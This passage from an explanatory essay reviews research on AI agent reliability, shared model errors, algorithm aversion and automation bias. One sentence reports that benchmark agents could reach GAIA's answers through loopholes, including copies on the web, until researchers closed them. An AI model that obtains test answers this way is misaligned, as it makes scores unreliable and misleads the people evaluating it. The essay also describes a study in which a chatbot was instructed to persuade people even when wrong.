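and the agent's overall score is the average across tasks. With five attempts, an agent that succeeds every time scores 1. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. An agent that fails all five times also scores 1, since its behaviour is perfectly consistent, though useless.

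The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, including consequential actions such as refunds and cancellations. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so the group used only the other 26. Each agent attempted every task five times. The group also reworded the instructions, made tools fail a fifth of the time, altered data formats and asked the agents to rate their own confidence.

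Accuracy rose much faster over the two years than reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to attempt a task. Most agents handled broken tools well but became less accurate when someone merely reworded the instructions. On τ-bench, the most common violations in every model were wrong charges and refunds, so at least some agent errors cluster around a particular kind of work.

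Newer models are better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence more closely matches how often they succeed. But an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated and gives its user no idea which results to check. The group therefore also measured how often an agent gives a higher confidence rating to a task it completed than to one it failed. Random ratings would score 50%. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the group's updated results, lists scores from 54% to 75%, and the most accurate of the 15 agents, which completed 80% of its tasks, got 54%. On this measure, Schneier and Sanders' complaint about missing warnings still holds for agents.

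The update added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor. The researchers also closed three loopholes that gave agents access to GAIA's answers, including copies of the answers on the web. They corrected the consistency formula after four readers spotted a mistake. The earlier version gave zero to any task without five identical outcomes, so the preliminary scores of 30% to 75% in Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's *New Paper* were the share of tasks on which all five attempts succeeded or all five failed. The corrected scores run from 0.55 to 0.87.

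The tracker does not yet include GPT-6, Gemini 4 or the latest Claude models, so the gap may have narrowed since. Progress in accuracy is also hard to compare with progress in reliability. Across the tracker's 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% and overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87, but the worst agent already scores 0.69, partly because it fails so consistently. The researchers note that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they don't expect this because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also concede that reliability would stop mattering if agents became accurate enough, and put the threshold for unsupervised high-stakes work between 99.9% and 99.999%.

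### Two systems that are right 80% of the time

Suppose an office has 1,000 invoices to process, 200 of them handwritten, and can choose between two systems. The predictable system processes every printed invoice correctly and fails on every handwritten one. The erratic system has a 20% chance of failing on any invoice, printed or handwritten. Both get 800 right on average, so they would score about the same on an ordinary accuracy test.

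The office can avoid all of the predictable system's errors by giving the 200 handwritten invoices to a clerk and leaving the rest to the machine. If the system is erratic, it will still get about 160 of the remaining 800 invoices wrong whichever 200 the clerk takes, and nobody will know which. She would have to check all 800 to find every error, so the machine would save her little work.

Asking the same question several times can make the erratic system more accurate. Schneier and Sanders recommend this for language models because a machine does not get tired of repetition. If the office runs the system five times on each invoice and takes the majority answer, it will be right about 94% of the time, provided the failures are independent. That still leaves about 58 errors in 1,000 invoices, at five times the cost. Repetition also doesn't help when an agent has already acted on an error,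 such as by sending a refund.

Real agents fall between these two in outcome consistency. The predictable system would score 1, while the erratic one would score 0.36 with a very large number of attempts and about 0.49 with five, because some tasks would give five identical outcomes by chance. The three agents on the tracker with accuracy close to 80% scored between 0.81 and 0.87. They were closer to the predictable system, failing mostly on the same tasks each time, which is evidence against the idea that AI errors are random.

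Even so, the office can use this consistency only if someone can tell beforehand which tasks will fail. Handwriting is easy to see, but if the predictable system failed on 200 invoices with nothing visible in common, the clerk would have to discover them one by one, and her list wouldn't help with next month's invoices. The agents' own confidence ratings help little. An agent may also handle a task in one wording and fail it in another, and the same three agents kept only 85% to 90% of their accuracy when the researchers reworded the instructions. So the errors may look scattered to a user even when they are fairly repeatable in the laboratory.

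### People are inconsistent too

Human experts are not perfectly consistent either. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an experiment at an insurance company. Underwriters, who decide what to charge for insurance, independently priced the same five fictional customers. Typically, two underwriters differed by 55% of the average of their two prices, roughly the gap between quotes of $800 and $1,400. Most of the underwriters and their managers had expected a difference about a fifth as large.

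Unwanted variation in judgements is called noise, as opposed to bias, which pushes judgements in the same direction. When 208 criminal judges recommended sentences for 16 fictional cases, they all agreed on whether to imprison the offender in only three. In one case, the average recommended prison term was 1.1 years, but one judge recommended 15 years.

These figures can't be compared directly with the Princeton scores, because they measure disagreement between different people, while Rabanser and colleagues compare an agent with itself. The closer human equivalent is what *Noise* calls occasion noise, in which the same person judges the same case differently because of mood, fatigue or the weather. College admissions officers, for example, gave more weight to academic strengths on cloudy days. *Noise* suggests that occasion noise is usually a small part of the total, and that lasting differences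 between people matter more.

If this is right, each person is often fairly consistent, but people differ from one another. A colleague who works with one underwriter for years can learn that she is strict about old wiring and allow for it, much as the clerk does with handwriting. A customer who is assigned an underwriter at random can't do this, so his price depends partly on chance.

An insurer could remove most of that variation in prices by using a single model to price every customer. The model might sometimes give different answers to the same question, but its pricing would not differ systematically between offices. That would be fairer in one respect, since similar customers would pay similar prices. However, any mistake in the model's pricing would affect all of them.

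### When every office uses the same model

Imagine that 100 offices each handle the same kind of case, and that each has a 5% chance of getting it wrong. If the errors are independent, an average of five offices will err. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the number typically strays from the average, is

√(100 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 2.2.

More than ten offices will be wrong only about once in 100 cases, and it is practically impossible for every office to be wrong at once.

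Now suppose all 100 offices use one model, which also errs on 5% of cases but gives every office the same answer. In 95 cases out of 100 nobody errs, and in the other five everybody does. The average is still five wrong offices per case, but the standard deviation is now

100 × √(0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 21.8.

This matters even when errors only partly coincide. If the correlation between any two offices' errors is only 0.1, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, the standard deviation is already about 7.2.

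If two offices are each wrong in one case in 20 and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in one case in 400. If they share a model, both will be wrong in one case in 20, and someone wrongly turned down by the first office will get the same answer from the second. A 2021 analysis by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan examined such "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers use the same system. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises it, a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker separately and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judges would. The same paper notes that many tasks allow several equally accurate models that disagree about individual people, so offices could sometimes use different models without losing accuracy.

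Using AI models from different companies may reduce shared errors less than one would hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. Each error was the model's probability of yes minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlations between the errors of different companies' models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, so the models tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar methods of training on human feedback and similar designs as possible reasons.

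But those correlations overstate how much the models have in common, because each model's error is calculated from the same outcome. Two forecasters who gave every question a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had learned nothing from the same source. Some of the extreme forecasts also suggest that the training data contained the answers to some questions.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one should expect. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so their results would match 68% of the time. But if both always get the easier half of the questions right and each has a 60% chance on the other half, their results will match 76% of the time, even if the models have nothing in common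 except that the same questions are hard for both. People also find some questions harder than others, so the same applies to them.

For someone who wants a second opinion, how much two models' errors overlap matters more than why they overlap. If both models fail on the same hard cases, the second gives her little protection, whether they learned the same falsehood or just lack the same facts. Asking a person might be better, but only if people don't fail on those cases too. The forecasting study doesn't show whether they do, because it compared models only with one another. Human experts' errors are not independent either, since doctors read the same textbooks and underwriters follow the same guidelines.

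Shared errors are easier to correct in one respect, because a single correction can reach every office. When Anthropic's engineers found the fault that put Thai and Chinese characters into English answers, they could reverse one change instead of retraining thousands of people. But someone has to notice the error first, and offices that all get the same wrong answer will not find it by comparing results.

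## Do people lose trust faster after a machine's error than after a person's?

An office that discovers its system has processed a batch of invoices wrongly has to decide whether to keep using it, and might decide differently if a clerk had made the same mistakes. The best-known evidence that people react more strongly to a machine's errors than to a person's comes from Dietvorst and colleagues, who coined the term "algorithm aversion".

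Psychologists had known since the 1950s that simple statistical formulas usually forecast things like grades and parole violations better than human experts do. A 2000 review of 136 studies found that the formulas had an average advantage of 10%. Many people still preferred human forecasts, and researchers had many theories about why but little evidence. Dietvorst's group suspected that people are willing to use an algorithm until they see it make a mistake, as all forecasters eventually do.

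### Betting on a model or a person

The group ran five studies in which participants and a statistical model forecast the same real outcomes from real data. In three studies, they forecast a business student's percentile rank among classmates, and participants saw eight facts about each student, such as test scores and the quality of an essay. In the other two, they forecast where an American state ranked, from 1 to 50, by number of departing airline passengers. The model was more accurate than the participants in every study.

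| Study | Participants | Forecast | Model's average error | Human average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | Student's percentile | 22.1 | 26.6 |
| 2 | 206 | Student's percentile | 22.6 | 28.6 |
| 3a | 410 | State's rank | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| 3b | 1,036 | State's rank | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 354 | Student's percentile | 22.0 | 26.6 |

The researchers randomly divided the participants in Study 1 into four groups. The first group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true result after each one. The second watched the model make 15 forecasts and also saw the true results. The third made their own forecasts and saw the model's beside them. The fourth, a control group, skipped the practice. Everyone then chose to use either their own forecasts or the model's for all ten paid rounds, earning a dollar for every forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

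Studies 3a and 3b had the same four groups but only one paid forecast. In Study 4, people chose between the model and a participant from Study 1, so their own skill was not a factor. Study 2 showed everyone both sets of forecasts and varied the bonus rules.

In all four studies that compared groups, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it, while seeing the human perform did not significantly reduce bets on the human. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both perform, and for 610 of them the model had the smaller average error. These people were still among the least likely to choose it. In Study 1, the model's forecasts would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts.

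The confidence ratings from Study 1, on a scale from 1 to 5, follow a similar pattern.

| Forecasts seen beforehand | Confidence in the model | Confidence in oneself |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| One's own | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

People who had watched the model lost about half a point of confidence in it. Seeing their own errors barely lowered people's confidence in themselves, and the drop was not statistically significant.

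But these participants were comparing a machine with themselves, and people may judge themselves leniently for reasons unrelated to machines. Study 4 is a better test of how people judge someone else. Participants who had seen only the other participant's forecasts rated their confidence in that person at 2.79, against 3.11 in the control group. Those who had seen only the model's forecasts rated their confidence in it at 2.86, against 3.30. Confidence in the model still fell more, but the difference was much smaller than in Study 1. Among people who had seen both, confidence was only 0.14 lower than in the control group for the human and 0.43 lower for the model.

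The researchers repeated Study 3a with 1,036 people because some similar studies they had run before it gave weaker results. The larger study confirmed the effect. Among only the people who saw the model outperform the human, the drop in bets on the model was significant in Studies 1, 3b and 4 but not in Study 3a. The drop could also be modest. Among participants in Study 3b who thought the model more likely than themselves to make perfect forecasts, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

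### Losing confidence for good reason

Losing confidence in the model was often reasonable. The control group in Study 1 guessed that the model would come within five percentiles of the truth 47% of the time, but judging by the average bonus, it did so only about 18% of the time. People who had watched the model guessed 28%, which was still too high.

They also learned from their own errors. The control group expected their own forecasts to be that close 37% of the time, while people who had made practice forecasts expected 27%. The true figure was about 14%. In Study 3b, the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while those who had watched it expected 15. For their own forecasts, the expected number fell from 17 to 8. Even the lower estimates were far too high, since the model got 6 states right and the participants got 2.

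The claim that people learn more from a machine's errors than from their own holds for the confidence ratings but much less clearly for these estimates. People made their costly mistake when choosing which forecasts to bet on. In Study 1, those who had seen both sets of forecasts still thought the model would be close more often than they would, by 37% to 32%. Yet most people who had seen the model perform bet on the human, as did most participants who were equally confident in both. Participants seem to have chosen the model only when they thought it was clearly better, and the human even when they thought the two were about equal.

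### Preferring the algorithm before it errs

In Dietvorst's study, most participants who had seen no forecasts chose the model. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point this out in *Algorithm appreciation* and complain that other researchers cite the study as proof that people distrust algorithms in general.

In one of their own experiments, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. They then received advice, 163 pounds, and could revise their guess. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm simply took the average. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

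weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess).

The average was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would raise that guess by nine pounds for the algorithm and by six for people.

Logg and colleagues found the same preference for an algorithm's advice over a person's when people forecast the popularity of songs and guessed whether one stranger would be attracted to another. Researchers who were asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment expected the opposite. The preference weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

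These results are compatible with Dietvorst's, because the people guessing weights had not seen their adviser make a mistake. Someone can start with more faith in a machine than in a person and still lose that faith faster. But seeing errors does not always reverse the preference. Logg's group cites a 1999 study by Jaap Dijkstra in which people still preferred a computer's arguments after seeing it err.

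### When people can change their minds

Participants in Study 1 made one choice and had to keep it for ten rounds. Most people who use a navigation system or a medical device can ignore it one day and follow it the next. Lin studied this kind of repeated use in *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, using 221,000 decisions about insulin doses in which patients could rely on a dosing algorithm or their own judgement. Patients used the algorithm less after it made a mistake, but this drop was smaller than the increase in use after they made a mistake themselves. This is the opposite of what Dietvorst's explanation predicts.

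These mistakes did not occur at random. Patients may have overruled the algorithm in unusual situations, such as after a large meal, when their own mistakes would be more likely and easier to explain. Lin therefore also ran a controlled laboratory experiment, which produced both patterns. People were more tolerant of human errors when they made a single decision, and more tolerant of the algorithm's errors when they decided repeatedly. Lin concludes that seeing errors is not the basic cause of algorithm aversion and may even lead people to use algorithms more. However, the insulin data compare the algorithm only with the patient's own judgement, so they cannot show how patients would have reacted to a doctor who made the same mistakes.

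In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller compared an algorithm with a human adviser. Participants managed flood protection for an imaginary city and decided ten times how high to stack sandbags, losing money for every centimetre by which they missed the actual water level. Of the 87 people in the final analysis, 42 thought their advice came from an algorithm and 45 thought it came from an expert, but both groups received the same numbers. The advice was very bad in the first round, when following it cost 30% of the starting money, and good in all later rounds.

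Bad advice did not reduce people's reliance on the algorithm more than their reliance on the expert, and over the later rounds their reliance on the algorithm grew more. But the sample was small, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference right after the bad advice. In the University of Wisconsin's hospital experiment, by contrast, the bad advice came halfway through the trials, and many students then began to ignore the computer. An error may do more damage once people have formed expectations, but the two experiments differed in so many other ways that timing is only one possible explanation.

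### Blatant mistakes

*People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* (Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, 2026) reports four experiments in which blatant mistakes made people avoid algorithms more than answers that were equally wrong but harder to spot. The paper defines a blatant mistake as one that even people with little expertise confidently recognise. The result held for a statistical model in an estimation task and a language model in a reasoning task. In both tasks, people avoided another person who had made a blatant mistake much as they avoided the algorithm. Blatant mistakes also seemed to contribute to the aversion in a repeat of an influential earlier study.

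In another of the experiments, the researchers increased participants' expertise, which made them less inclined to abandon the algorithm. Experts notice more errors, but perhaps they can also see how much of the remaining advice is sound, whereas a novice can judge an adviser only by its most glaring mistakes.

If machines make more blatant mistakes than human advisers do, people will abandon them more often even if they hold both to the same standard. Schneier and Sanders give the example of a model claiming that cabbages eat goats, a mistake few humans would make. Dietvorst's group compared forecasters whose errors differed in size and perhaps also in how foolish they looked, so their studies cannot rule out that machines lost more trust for this reason.

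### Identical mistakes and familiar methods

Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, held the mistake constant. They told 594 people about a fictional college that tested how well it screened applicants. The test included old applications from 30 students who had later failed to graduate, and the screener missed 16 of them. Some participants read that the screener was an admissions officer and others that it was an algorithm. The researchers also varied which of the two the college usually used.

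When people were the usual screeners, participants rated the algorithm's mistakes at 5.01 on a six-point scale of seriousness and concern, and the officer's identical mistakes at 4.23. When algorithms were the usual screeners, the ratings were 4.91 and 4.60, so the gap shrank from 0.78 to 0.31. A second study, about loudspeaker inspectors, brought the total to 1,199 participants. Across the two studies, whether people or algorithms usually did the job had an especially strong influence on which screener or inspector participants recommended for the future. Where algorithms were usual, participants could even be biased against a human who had made a mistake.

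Tariq and colleagues suggest that people are harsher on whatever is not the established choice. This is plausible, but their description of the "usual method" combined ten years of use, adoption by 85% of similar users, and the claim that the whole system depended on it. Someone who believes that a college depends on its algorithm has a practical reason to be lenient. The participants also had nothing to lose, because they were rating a stranger's mistake rather than deciding whether to rely on the adviser themselves. The meta-analysis described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* is organised around the same distinction.

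### Averages over hundreds of studies

Several recent meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have examined whether people prefer human or machine advice. They usually report an effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combines 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment (*d* = 0.27). When either condition was missing, they preferred humans (*d* = 0.50). *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) covers two decades of consumer experiments and finds a small average aversion of 0.21, which approaches zero in the most recent years. Effects were also smaller in more realistic studies. *Automated Versus Human Agents*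 (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2025) analyses 327 studies and finds that customers may be sceptical of robots, chatbots and algorithms but value their performance.

The decline over time fits the idea that people grow more tolerant of familiar methods. However, these averages mostly concern people's general preferences, not how those preferences change after an error. An average of zero could hide the pattern Dietvorst's group described, if people favour the machine at first and then turn against it when it errs. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025), which combines 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion, reports an overall improvement of 0.23, so preferences can shift, though on average not by much.

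### Do people expect machines to be perfect?

One old explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect, so an error shocks them and they remember it. Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, cite three findings that support this. Dzindolet and colleagues reported in 2002 that people often believe algorithms perform almost perfectly. Madhavan and Wiegmann found in 2007 that people more readily excuse equivalent mistakes by humans. Renier and colleagues found that people lose trust in algorithms quickly, whatever the context or severity of the error.

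Dietvorst's data partly support this explanation. The control group in Study 3b expected the model to get 61% of the states exactly right and themselves to get 33%. These expectations were high, especially for the model, but far from perfection. People who had watched the model in Study 3a also said, on average, that it had done about as well as they expected. Their ratings would probably have been lower if disappointment were the main cause.

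Dietvorst and colleagues also tested whether people accept a less accurate human forecaster because they think a human is more likely to get a forecast exactly right. Participants thought the model was more likely to make a perfect forecast, even in groups that tended to bet on the human.

### Do people think machines cannot learn?

People might also give up on a machine because they expect it to repeat its mistakes. Participants in four of Dietvorst's studies rated humans better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. They rated the model better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently.

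Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, tested whether beliefs about the ability to learn from mistakes affect trust. They told 200 people about a psychologist or an algorithm that had judged personality traits correctly 80% of the time. On a seven-point scale, people trusted the psychologist more (4.99 versus 4.62) and thought her much more able to learn from mistakes (5.77 versus 4.48).

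In the next study, with 400 people, half of the participants learned that accuracy had risen over time, from 60% over the first three months to 70% over the first six and 80% over the first year. Trust in the algorithm rose from 4.48 to 5.00, while trust in the psychologist stayed at about 4.96, so the difference between them disappeared.

If the number of cases was the same every month, the algorithm with the improving record must have been right about 90% of the time in the last six months to bring the year's total up to 80%. A careful reader would therefore have reason to trust it more, whether or not she believed machines can learn. That doesn't explain why the same record didn't increase trust in the psychologist, so Reich and colleagues are probably right that people assume a human will learn and want evidence that a machine can.

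The assumption that people improve with practice can be wrong. In Dietvorst's Study 2, participants made 15 practice forecasts with feedback and then ten paid ones. Their average error fell only from 29.1 to 28.6 percentiles, while the model's stayed at 22.6. At that rate, they would have needed much more practice to catch up. Participants were right that the model would not improve, since it could not learn during the experiment, but they were too hopeful about their own improvement.

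### Betrayal and forgiveness

In *Till Tech Do Us Part*, Kormylo, Adjerid and colleagues consider the role of betrayal aversion in people's use of algorithms. Betrayal aversion is an extra reluctance to take a risk when the loss would come from a breach of trust rather than bad luck. On Baier's account of trust, machines cannot betray anyone, so betrayal aversion should make users warier of people than of machines. Betrayal could explain a harsher reaction to machines only if users feel betrayed by the machine or by the company that promised it would work, and an honest forecasting error is hardly a betrayal by either.

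In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) list "asymmetrical forgiveness" among five causes of algorithm aversion. They define it as a stronger negative reaction to an algorithm's error than to a human one, relying partly on Dietvorst's studies. This explanation seems circular to me, because the term mostly names the pattern that needs explaining. "Forgiveness" here also means little more than continued use, which is a separate matter from whether people blame humans and machines differently for harm.

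Sunstein and Gaffe offer one possible reason for the pattern. People expect even the best doctors and lawyers to err occasionally, and they may still need a doctor a few months after a misdiagnosis, so some of what looks like forgiveness is necessity. A diabetic who uses a dosing algorithm is in a similar position, since she needs insulin again within hours and her own judgement may be the only alternative. This might partly explain why the patients in Lin's data were so tolerant.

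### When one error should change a user's mind

It can be reasonable to react more sharply to a machine's error, even without any dislike of machines. Suppose a museum buys a system that identifies moths from photographs. The curator thinks there is a 95% chance that the system is sound, in which case it gets 1% of moths wrong. She allows a 5% chance that it is broken, perhaps because someone installed it badly, in which case it gets half of them wrong. She therefore expects an overall error rate of

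0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 3.45%.

The first moth she checks is wrong. Broken systems make many more errors than sound ones, so the error is strong evidence of a fault. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is broken is now

(0.05 × 0.50) ÷ 0.0345 ≈ 72.5%,

and the error rate she should expect has risen to

0.725 × 0.50 + 0.275 × 0.01 ≈ 36.5%.

A volunteer at the museum has identified 100 moths and got 20 wrong. If he gets another wrong, his error rate will rise from 20% to 20.8%, or 21 errors in 101. One mistake raised the system's expected error rate by 33 percentage points. The curator should give the next photograph to the volunteer, even though he would have made 21 mistakes and the system only one.

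In Turing's terms, she has taken a wrong answer as evidence of an error of functioning. How far her estimate should move depends on what she knew beforehand. If she had thought there was only a 1% chance that the system was broken, one error would raise its expected error rate to about 17%, and she should keep using it. She could lose confidence just as quickly in a new volunteer who had excellent references but no record at the museum. The kind of error also matters. A sound system might easily confuse two similar brown moths, so that mistake is only weak evidence that it is broken, but she has good reason to worry if it calls a butterfly a teapot. This fits the finding that blatant mistakes drive people away from both algorithms and other people.

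The curator should also trust the system again if she keeps checking its answers and they are all correct.

| Right answers after the error | Chance that the system is broken | Expected error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 57% | 29.0% |
| 2 | 40% | 20.7% |
| 3 | 25% | 13.4% |
| 5 | 8% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 1.1% |

After two right answers the system is level with the volunteer, and after three it is clearly better. A similar recovery occurred in the sandbag experiment, where participants saw the algorithm's advice in every round whether or not they followed it. If the curator had switched the system off after its first error, she would never have learned that it was reliable. A single decision gives people no chance to correct an overreaction, which may help explain why Lin found different results for single and repeated decisions.

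### Betting against the winner

The Bayesian argument does not justify betting against Dietvorst's model after watching it outperform you. Participants who did so had seen 10 or 15 of its forecasts next to their own, so they did not have to guess from one error whether it was broken. Nearly every forecast was off by some amount, as anyone's forecast of a student's career would be, and those misses were errors of conclusion, not signs of a fault. The bet depended on which forecaster was better, and the model had the better record in the forecasts they saw, even if they could reasonably have concluded that it was worse than they had hoped.

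In Study 1, the model's average error in the practice rounds was 23 percentiles and the participants' was 27, a difference that is easy to miss when feedback arrives one student at a time. Someone who started with strong faith in her own judgement might reasonably keep it after 15 forecasts. This reasoning is weaker for the airline forecasts, where the model's errors were about half the size of the participants'. It also does not explain why people who had seen the model do better were less likely to choose it than people who had seen nothing.

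Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates two possible reasons for such choices. People may believe that algorithms are less able, or they may simply dislike using them. In her mathematical model, better information about quality weakens the influence of mistaken beliefs but does not change the dislike. Many of Dietvorst's participants bet on the human when they were equally confident in both, which looks more like a preference than a belief. A wish to make one's own decisions, another of Sunstein and Gaffe's five causes, could explain some of this, but not the result of Study 4, where neither forecaster was the participant and seeing the model perform still made people less willing to choose it.

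Antoniou found evidence of neither source in her own preregistered experiment, in which people judged whether answers to economic questions were correct. They did not systematically favour answers they thought came from human economists over those they thought came from chatbots. But the experiment did not test what happens after an error, because participants judged separate answers and never had to decide whether to return to an adviser that had made a mistake. She also cites a 2024 study by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf that tested the effect of better information more directly. Telling people how well an algorithm performed made them more willing to rely on it, but they still used it less than its performance justified.

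## How do users respond when chatbots and AI agents get things wrong?

In most experiments on trust after an error, the researchers told participants the right answers. People who ask a chatbot about a rash or a tax rule usually don't get that help, and they may have asked because they couldn't judge the answer themselves. They may therefore not notice an error, in which case it can't affect their trust.

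### Errors that nobody notices

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Researchers studied it in aviation, medicine and the armed forces long before chatbots existed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms, acting on wrong advice and overlooking problems that the system fails to flag, as when a doctor misses a tumour because the software did not mark it. The report also cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Chatbots may make the problem worse because their fluent explanations make their advice more believable, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out.

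Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what it takes for people to stop following a chatbot that is always wrong. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how many people it persuaded in that last conversation.

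| Experiment | Participants | Told the right answers? | After four right answers | After two right, two wrong | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | 97 | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

The first two experiments ended with a question the participant was unsure about. The third was a harder test for the chatbot, since it had to talk people out of the right answer they were most confident of. In both settings, four wrong answers in a row made people warier only if someone told them the answers were wrong. (The gap between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance.)

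Participants had some sense of when the chatbot was wrong. In the second experiment, they first discussed a question they felt confident about. When the chatbot disagreed with them, it persuaded 88% if it was right and 54% if it was wrong. But those who resisted a wrong answer were apparently no more careful in later conversations. Without confirmation that the chatbot was wrong, they may have concluded only that it disagreed with them.

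A fourth experiment gave participants either a chatbot or a human adviser, without telling them which. All participants learned the right answers. When the first conversation began with a disagreement, the chatbot persuaded participants 83% of the time and the humans 50%. In the last conversation, the chatbot persuaded 90% of people after four right answers and 55% after a mixed record. The humans' record made little difference (51% and 45%). Trust in the chatbot mostly started high and fell when people learned of its errors.

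These rates are probably higher than an ordinary chatbot's honest mistakes would produce, because the researchers told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie. But they also warned participants that the adviser might be wrong.

People who could consult a faulty AI assistant did worse on reasoning problems than people without an assistant in three experiments by Shaw and Nave, which had 1,372 participants and are described in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). Consulting the assistant also made people more confident, even when it led them to a wrong answer. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender".

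Other experiments have found much less automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists examined tissue samples, gave a first estimate and then saw the AI's. They abandoned a correct estimate after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, and corrected a wrong one after good advice in 29. The 560 assessments include those where the AI was right, so the pathologists must have followed more than 7% of the wrong suggestions.

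Prior knowledge probably explains part of the difference. The pathologists had a trained opinion before they saw any advice, whereas Jones and colleagues chose questions that students answered no better than chance. In all four of their experiments, the more confident people were in their own answer, the less often they changed it in response to the chatbot.

### Unchecked use at work

Telangana Today cites a global study in which 66% of workers relied on AI at work without verifying its output. BGNES's *50% of workers do not fully trust the artificial intelligence they use* reports that 56% said they had made mistakes at work because of unchecked AI use. Yet *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025, found that more than half were unwilling to trust AI.

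People can distrust AI and still use its output unchecked, since checking takes time and they often use AI to save time. Some of the 66% may also have skipped the check only now and then. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026) reports a lower figure from a survey that asked how often people check. Resume Now, a company that sells an AI résumé builder, surveyed over 1,000 American workers, and 35% said they rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it.

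Engineers seem more careful. In a survey reported by Allwork.Space (2026), only 6% of American engineers trusted AI results without verification, and 52% checked them with quick manual calculations. Such a check may take a minute, whereas a manager who asks for a summary of a 60-page contract would have to read the contract to check it. All these figures are self-reported, and some respondents may be reluctant to admit carelessness.

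### Can the system warn its users?

Most chatbots display the same notice that they can make mistakes whether an answer is right or wrong. A warning that appeared mainly on wrong answers would be more useful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether a model's stated uncertainty could provide such a warning. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with a language model's answers, four right and four wrong. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer, a third saw a figure for each step of its reasoning, and a fourth saw doubtful words shaded in red. Participants could search the web or follow links to check the answers.

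None of the three displays reliably made people more accurate, though all of them changed behaviour. People who saw the shaded words agreed with the model more often. The other two displays lowered people's confidence in their own answers without making them agree with the model more. Figures for each step also made people check less themselves, perhaps because the display already felt like a check.

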